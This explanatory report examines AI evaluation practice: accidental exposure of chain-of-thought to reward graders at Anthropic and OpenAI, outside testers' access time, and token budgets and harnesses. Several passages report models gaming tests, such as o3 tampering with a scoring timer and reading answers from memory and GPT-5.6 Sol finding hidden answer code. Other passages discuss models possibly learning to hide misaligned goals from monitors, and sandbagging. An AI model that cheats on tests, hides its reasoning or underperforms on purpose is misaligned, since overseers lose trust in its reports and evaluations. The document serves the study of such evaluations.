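A developer may not have a representative sample of environments before it trains the first model on them, but it does by the time it trains the next. Anthropic could have caught the larger error by checking Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, which might have kept it out of Mythos Preview.

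### Whether the exposure changed the models

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning without showing that reasoning. In one test, Anthropic replaced the reasoning text with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems as well as before. This is fairly good evidence that the model does not use a private code when it does mathematics, but little evidence about what the model leaves out of its reasoning text.

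One commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that the error could not have caused harm, because office work and computer use are judged by whether the model completes the task, so the reward code would not have needed to use the reasoning. Another replied that developers naturally include general standards of conduct in a grader's instructions, and that a grader would then mark down an episode whose reasoning showed an intention to misbehave. Even a grader told to look only at the result might mark an episode down if the model wrote that it was going to cheat. Anthropic's statement that preference models sometimes received the reasoning supports the reply. The first commenter's argument is much stronger for episodes scored by a simple program, such as one that compares a number with the correct answer.

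The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 offers a rough comparison. According to the commenter who cited the system cards, the large drop in exposure had no significant effect on the results of tests of how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning. This is mildly reassuring, but the two models presumably differ in other ways, and Opus 4.8 could have inherited habits from earlier models through its training data.

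OpenAI investigated the effects in more detail and concluded that they were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research describes two main pieces of evidence. First, graders that could read the reasoning gave scores similar to those of graders that could not. A grader with access and a grader without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently. Second, OpenAI tracked a *monitorability score*, which measures how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found that it stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

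OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. Various amounts of RL did not change the properties OpenAI examined in the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt concerns effects too rare or too weak for these tests to detect. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree in, say, 3% of cases merely because their instructions are worded differently, nobody would notice that access had changed the score in another 1%.

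In the review's hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could gradually learn not to mention such goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would not change. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share the reason. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the exposure had taught the models to leave out misaligned goals or other worrying things.

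Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The greater loss would be to research, because the company would have trained away evidence that a model had bad goals. Later models that learn from the affected ones could also have the same problem.

A tiny share can still be a large amount of training. Redwood's reviewer assumes that the effect on the chain of thought scales with the reasoning's influence on the score. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the standard deviation in scores, then 100 million episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 episodes scored only on the reasoning. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption. The amount of RL in OpenAI's training is a trade secret, but it may be so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the training in almost any published experiment on the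 subject.

How convincing OpenAI's case is therefore depends on how much the reader trusts the company. The reviewer found it very reasonable if the undisclosed details support it, but not at all convincing if OpenAI reported selectively. OpenAI did respond to criticism of the draft by adding answers to the reviewer's most important questions. One figure the reviewer still wanted was the average difference between graders' scores with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of all scores. This would put a direct limit on how much of the reward could have come from the chain of thought, and publishing it doesn't seem to require disclosing the size of the run.

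Training on a model's answers can also change how it reasons, so accidental exposure may not be the main reason to distrust a model's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause. He suspects that Claude models don't clearly separate reasoning from answering, so training pressure on the answers also affects the reasoning. If he is right, a company could keep every chain of thought away from its reward code and still end up with reasoning that leaves out a good deal.

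### How easily Anthropic could have prevented it

Redwood Research criticises Anthropic more for making a similar mistake again than for the damage. It argues that after the smaller error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its processes so that reasoning could not reach the reward code by another route. Redwood takes the repetition as evidence that those processes are not reliable enough for the pace of progress Anthropic expects. It worries about how the same carelessness would affect a more capable model, especially as developers hand more work to AI agents that may overlook such faults.

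In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It wrote that these errors did not pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting the errors and encouraged it to continue, since outsiders could not have examined them otherwise. It noted that Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview's safety did not rest heavily on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Redwood believes that Anthropic takes more care with the parts of its safety plan that it considers more important.

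Redwood estimates that one person would have needed a few hours to notice the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks to build a process that caught faulty environments somewhat reliably before training. Redwood admits that it is speculating about Anthropic's internal workings, but it suspects that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that every environment kept the reasoning out.

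Another commenter on the post pointed out that software companies routinely prevent such errors with *integration tests*, automatic checks that run before a change goes live. A test could insert a recognisable phrase into the chain of thought and block any environment whose reward code receives it. This would be easy enough to run on every environment, so it would have had a good chance of catching the error that a random sample needs 30,000 checks to find. It would not have helped with Opus 4, because someone first has to decide that the reward code must never receive the reasoning.

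## How much time testers get before a model is released

A company's own staff can check its training environments at any point in development, but outside testers usually see a model only near the end, sometimes in the last few days before release. The company decides how much time they get. Days of access are the simplest measure of outside testing effort, and the EU has had a reference figure for them since July 2025.

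### What the EU's Code of Practice specifies

The figure is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published for developers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but signing it brings a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Appendix 3.4 lists what a company must give the teams that test its models.

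| Resource | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| People | Adequate staff, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activity, raw outputs and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures |
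| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results |

The Code gives a number only for time, with "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most systemic risks and most kinds of test.

Because the 20 days are an example and not a minimum, a company that allowed 12 days could argue that its tests were routine. The Code also doesn't specify when the period starts. The time includes designing and debugging a test, and a team can do much of that on an older model before it sees the new one, so a company might claim 20 days of testing after giving only 10 days of access.

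Appendix 3.5 extends these resources to independent outside evaluators, whom a company must bring in unless one of two exemptions applies. The first covers models at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second covers companies that fail to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company using the second exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Searching for 20 business days and then testing for 20 more takes eight weeks, so a company that starts looking late will be tempted to shorten the testing.

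The company must also tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a report what access and resources it gave its own testers and outside ones. It can instead have the outside testers report their part directly, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The regulator can therefore compare specified and delivered time for each model. The public may never see the figures, because companies have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

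The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, nevertheless used the two appendices as a standard when it compared outside testing at eight developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the EU, published a best-practice document for evaluators in July 2026.

### The Financial Times report

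The best-known claim about delivered testing time comes from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released its model o3. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said that testers now had "just days" for work that used to take several months. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes got less than a week, and quotes one who called this reckless at a time when the company should be more cautious.

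OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Comparing six months with a few days probably overstates the change, because the six months seem to cover all the testing of GPT-4, while the few days are what some testers got with later models. A company can test a model for months and still give each outside group only a week. But eight people, some of them OpenAI staff, said testers had less time than before, and Heidecke defended the pace in reply without giving a figure.

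Some of the criticism concerned the kind of testing rather than its length. OpenAI had committed to test for misuse by fine-tuning models on, for example, biological data to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. According to The Decoder, the company had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included one such result for GPT-4o and none for anything newer. If that is right, OpenAI ran none of the promised tests on its newer models, regardless of how many days testers had. OpenAI answered that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. These tests need custom datasets and outside experts, so they are hard to fit into a short schedule.

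When the newsletter Obsolete later asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A former employee told the newsletter that safety work was hard to follow even from inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

### What METR had for o3

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, was one of o3's outside testers. OpenAI writes in its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the length as three weeks.

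Both may be right, because three weeks contain 15 business days. In that case, METR had 75% of the time in the Code's example. If OpenAI meant 15 calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 business days, or 50–55% of the time in the example. Either way, OpenAI broke no rule, because the Code came out three months later.

METR said it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*. It expected more effort would have brought out better performance.

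OpenAI's system card lists four other outside testers but not how long they had access. A week before GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, METR received a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved before the final version.

| Release | Outside tester | Length of access | Version tested | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier checkpoint | 25% |
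| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | 50–75% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, the US and UK government institutes | Not stated | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Unknown |

In late 2024, before these releases, METR had about ten days with an earlier checkpoint of o1. Its testing time then fell to a week and later rose to 15 days or more. All three periods are short, but they don't show the steady decline that the newspaper reports might suggest.

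The system card also leaves out whether METR had a version of o3 without its safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as a model that can't do it. The UK institute received an early version of the safeguards as well, so it could test them.

### Why a count of days can mislead

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 people each hold ten test conversations a day with a model. In six months, or about 125 working days, they would hold 25,000 conversations. A program that runs 1,000 copies of the model in parallel on one-hour tasks would complete 24,000 attempts in one day. If testing is measured only by the number of attempts, OpenAI could have cut it from months to days with almost no loss.

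Somebody still has to read the results. Reading 24,000 records at ten minutes each takes 4,000 hours, or 20 working days for 25 people. Another model can do most of the reading, but it may miss behaviour that nobody told it to look for.

Automation will also make the Code's figure outdated. The independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text. Some tests won't get much faster, though. The Code's examples include human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, and more chips don't make the participants work faster.

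A count of days also doesn't show which version of the model the testers had. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company later changes, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Changes after testing can be substantial. Anthropic restored a missing safety dataset after Apollo had finished testing Claude Opus 4, and the released model was apparently safer than the one Apollo tested. Later training could also make a model more dangerous.

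Testers can check for such changes by repeating some of their tests on the final version. OpenAI gave its outside testers the launch candidates of o3, although it says METR's results came from earlier checkpoints. A quick repeat will reveal a large change but not a small change in rare behaviour. If a checkpoint cheats in 1% of attempts and the final model in 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

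Testers may also lack access to the model's reasoning. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs to suggest *sandbagging*, deliberately performing worse than it could. But according to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, outputs wouldn't necessarily reveal sandbagging, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. Another 15 days with the same outputs would have done little to establish whether o3 was sandbagging.

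### Time to follow up surprises

The number of days testers get is a fairly good measure of whether they have time to investigate something they didn't expect. Testers of GPT-4 found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly. With one month of access, they would have missed those capabilities unless they had worked much faster.

In METR's test of o3, the model tried to cheat to get a higher score in about 1% of all attempts. On a task that asked it to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by changing the timer so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. In another case, it found the correct answer in the testing program's memory and submitted it as its own, according to The Decoder.

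When testers discover that a model cheats, they also have to find out which other scores the cheating inflated, whether the model cheats more on some kinds of task, and whether it would cheat when working for a customer. METR counted successful cheating as failure, so its estimate of o3's abilities depended on detecting the cheating. It published its o3 results on 16 April 2025 and a separate article on cheating by recent models on 5 June. The seven-week gap may have had other causes, but it was more than twice as long as METR's access to o3 before release.

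Surprises can also make a model look weaker than it is. METR found that small improvements to its own software raised o1's performance substantially, and that many of the remaining failures looked fixable. When its access ended, METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what o1 could do. A test meant to show that a model is not yet dangerous is of little use without such a limit.

A small cut in access can remove all of the time testers have for following up on unexpected results. Suppose a team has 20 days and needs five to get its tests running, four to run them and six to analyse the results, which leaves five for follow-up. If the company allows only 15 days, a 25% cut, the team can still finish every planned test and its report may look complete, but it has no time to investigate anything unexpected.

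The same example supports OpenAI's defence. If automation halves the time for running and analysis, the team gets its five days back within the shorter period. So a shorter period need not mean worse testing, as long as testers keep the time automation saves and the company doesn't use it to release the model earlier.

### Shorter windows and continuous testing

Developers also argue that the period just before release is the wrong measure of testing effort. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the large AI developers, describes a process in which a company's own teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safety measures, with outside assessments as a supplement where appropriate. On this view, an outside tester's two weeks are a small part of the total effort, and a company that has tested every major checkpoint should not need to start again with the last one. The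 results of a long test before release can also become outdated quickly, because companies keep changing models and giving them new tools.

Evaluators accept part of this. METR wrote in its report on o3 and o4-mini, which TechCrunch quoted, that capability testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI's summary of that report lists testing during development as one thing that might give stronger assurance. Neither statement implies that testers need less time before release.

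The Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for companies to run lighter tests at set points throughout development and a full assessment before release. After release, they must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where available, and the matching version with the fewest safety measures. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

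One objection to relying on continuous testing is that the company does most of it. METR received only a subset of OpenAI's internal results for o3, and an outsider who sees only a selection can't tell what is missing. This would be less of a problem for an outside evaluator who worked inside the company all year, if the company let them choose what to examine.

The other objection is that a company can't use the results of testing after release to decide whether to release the model. Those results are still useful, but they can only lead to a repair or a withdrawal, while a finding before release can delay the model. Withdrawal hardly works for a model that people can download, because the company can't recall the copies.

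On balance, the developers' case is convincing for risks they already know how to test, where an automated run on the final model may take a day and miss little. It is much weaker for a model that does something new, as o3 did. A company could therefore promise a short fixed testing period, plus an extension whenever testers report a serious surprise, capped at, say, another 20 business days to prevent endless delay. The record of extensions the company granted or refused would be easier to interpret than the number of testing days alone.

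## How hard a model is tested: tokens, attempts and tools

Testers who get 20 days with a model still have to decide how many tokens, attempts and tools to give it. *Elicitation* is the work an evaluator does to bring out a model's best performance. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has the skill, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the evaluator may have stopped the model too early, given it only one try or left out a tool it needed. This uncertainty matters most when a company cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release.

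### What sets the effort

The most basic setting is the *token budget*, which limits how much text a model may read or produce on a task. A model that works in many steps rereads much of the record of its earlier steps each time, so the total can reach millions of tokens. The evaluator also chooses how many attempts the model gets and whether to tell it when an attempt has failed.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Many harnesses now include *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary so the model can keep working after its context window is full.

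Prompts have less predictable effects. METR (2026) believes the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats on it. An evaluator can also fine-tune a model on material related to the task, which OpenAI had reportedly done only with its older models. Tuning the prompt or the model may raise a score a lot, but it makes the result harder to compare with that of a model that was tuned less.

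The evaluator also needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal counts as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than its predecessor on most of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic ran with safeguards off, but the two performed about equally with safeguards on. Someone who tested only the protected versions would have missed the improvement.

### Token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested how much a larger budget helps models with hacking tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each ran some of its private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns, far more than was usual in evaluations. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million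 tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so later gains take far more tokens than early ones. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so one at 1.25 billion might cost $250, and a proper evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

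A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on a week's work. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget strongly affects estimates of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. For cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that the best models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in horizon from one model to the next over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

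AISI deliberately used the 2.5-million-token limit. Without it, models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon, so the 14-hour figure is probably the rougher of the two. A low limit is a sensible way to compare models, as long as readers don't mistake the result for the most the models can do.

Outside cybersecurity, the effect of a larger token budget varies widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of tasks. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was right and five times without, and let the models submit repeatedly. The last column of the table gives a rough average gain for each tenfold increase in the budget.

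| Test | Usual budget | Budget tried | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
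| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores. The total TerminalBench gain looks small because its budget rose by only 37%. HealthBench scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, each worth about 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

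AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, but a model can't test a medical answer this way.

### Repeated attempts

The sampling formula given earlier also applies to repeated independent attempts, with the model's chance of success on each attempt replacing the share of faulty items. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in 10 tries, and a 63% chance in 100 tries. A 1% success rate is therefore not very reassuring for a task such as breaking into a server, where an attacker can try again and can tell when an attempt has worked.

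The formula applies to one task at a time and can be badly wrong when applied to an average success rate. Suppose a model scores 1% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance of solving each task, it would solve about 63 of them given 100 tries at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, the extra tries would add nothing. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to run each task repeatedly and publish the results task by task.

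More attempts can also leave less budget for each one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones with the same combined budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

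When a model makes several attempts, someone also has to pick out the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly added 25 points to its score if it was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points if it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues consider this feedback realistic for code or formal proofs, which a computer can check, but less so for open-ended expert questions.

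A model can get the same score in two runs by solving different problems. In an older example from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs with different software, and eight distinct problems across both.

### Two or five Erdős problems

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a mathematics test that shows the effect of both a larger budget and more attempts. For the test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

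A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
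| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved the first two every time within the standard budget. Each solution to the other three cost more than $300, and at least half of the attempts at them failed.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps Astra's score at 3% because the extra attempts followed no fixed rules. That is the right score for comparing Astra with other models, which got no extra attempts. The better number for what Astra can do is 5, which is only a minimum.

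Astra also made 172 failed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, between two and five at each. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a particular conjecture on each attempt, three attempts would all fail 30% of the time, so the failures are weak evidence about any single conjecture. Together, though, they make it unlikely that many of the 56 were easy for Astra to solve at these budgets.

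By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Those solutions could be due to a stronger model or to a larger effort, so they don't show what Astra would have done with more money.

### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness can affect a score more than any budget does. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests how well a model learns by exploring unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

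The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and compacts the record when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of *reasoning effort*, which specifies how much a model should reason before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
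|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Provider Adapter harness and no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The better results also cost less, and on the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Ranking the quality of these tests by money or tokens spent would have put them in the wrong order.

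OpenAI had found the same problem when testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

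OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an effect in the same direction. ARC Prize still argues that its Standard harness gives the fairest comparison, because every company's model works under the same minimal conditions. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use its products. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

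Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. TNW admits it made the same mistake.

### When more effort does not settle the result

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

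| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

More attempts would narrow the range around the first estimate, but they can't settle whether cheating should count as failure. A model that cheats on a 40-hour task might have been able to solve it honestly, or it might have cheated because it was stuck. In the first case, the usual rule of counting cheating as failure underestimates the model's ability.

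More attempts could improve the middle estimate. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, and the model might not cheat on some new attempts. But if it nearly always cheats on a task, the evaluator has to close the loophole or rewrite the instructions, which makes it a different test.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of others, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied.

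### When the stated effort is wrong

Readers comparing scores have to rely on the evaluator's description of the effort, which can be wrong. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and six days later corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget".

The correction concerns a set-up in which one copy of the model, the orchestrator, divides a task among other copies and waits for their results. This set-up produced the card's best score on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web.

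| Set-up | Token limit | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Team of five | 5 million in total | 85.4% |
| Orchestrator and helpers | None for the orchestrator (first given as 1 million) | 88.5% |

Nothing capped the orchestrator's tokens, so its top score of 88.5% doesn't show how well this set-up works on a fixed budget. The original text would have suggested that it reached that score under a tight limit. Anthropic also plotted scores against tokens used and noted that groups of models used more tokens than a single model, which gave careful readers some warning. The corrected card still contains a sentence about the team of five that could be read as saying the orchestrator had a 1-million-token limit.

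In the Erdős test, Epoch AI mistakenly let some attempts run past the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated costs from an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost $545–572, or 182–191% of the specified amount.

Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the true prices and excluded a solution to conjecture 1 that had cost $405. This could not fully correct the pricing error, because Astra's budget tool had shown about $140 left when the model had already spent $300, and the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

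### Looking for a plateau

Evaluators usually judge whether a budget was large enough by plotting the score against it. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens would probably add little in that set-up. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its simulated network attacks, and the results were still improving at the limit.

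McFadyen and colleagues turned this into a rule. They take the gain between half the budget and the full budget, and divide it by log10(2), about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / 0.3.

They call the remaining growth weak if the result is below one point, which means the score must rise by less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. This is a very strict test for the amount of data they had. A curve for 100 tasks with five runs each rests on 500 runs, so each success adds 0.2 points, and it takes only two late successes for the curve to count as rising. On FrontierMath, with only 60 runs per curve, one is enough. This sensitivity may be why their results for SWE-Bench Pro follow no clear pattern from model to model.

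Even a real plateau can mislead, because it applies only to the set-up that produced it. With the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra gained 16 points when reasoning effort rose from medium to high, then 4.5 and 3.4 points at the next two steps. It solved nearly everything with the other harness, although extending the Standard curve might have suggested a ceiling below 70%.

A stopping rule can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 92–100% of the runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way, so a larger budget could not have changed them.

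Scores on very long tasks can plateau at zero. An evaluator who counted only complete successes on The Last Ones and stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen every model's score stay at zero. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this by scoring the attack's 32 steps separately. A model's score could also plateau because it deliberately underperformed, however much effort the evaluator made.

Irregular suggests another way to choose a budget, the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure falls while more attempts succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that still fail. AISI and Irregular saw this pattern in their results. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an ordinary criminal could afford. A government determined to break into one network might spend far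 more, so a worst-case test should use a larger budget.

### A second team and a full record

A second team can find faults that a budget curve would not show, as OpenAI did with the ARC-AGI-3 harness. The first result becomes much more credible if the second team builds its own harness and gets about the same score, but if the new harness triples the score, the first result mostly reflected the first team's harness.

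The developer's engineers know best how to get good work out of a model, but their incentives depend on the test. They want a high score in mathematics and may be content with a low one in hacking. The second team for a dangerous-capability test should therefore include outsiders, with the same access and technical help as the developer's staff.

Evaluators should also publish enough for others to judge the effort, including the budget, the number of attempts, the harness and the stopping rule. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives much of this information for another set of unsolved problems. Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run, and Epoch AI says it still hopes to try better elicitation.

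The record should include failures too. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. In a safety test, a company has the opposite incentive and might leave out the one harness with which the model succeeded.

It also helps to publish the number of tokens each run used, not just the limit. Epoch AI could correct its Erdős results only because it had kept those counts.

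## The lowered reasoning setting in Claude Code

Evaluators can give a model a fixed number of tokens, but most paying users either choose a level of reasoning effort or use the company's default. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming assistant. After six weeks of complaints, it published a postmortem on 23 April attributing the problems to this change and two others.

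### What an effort setting specifies

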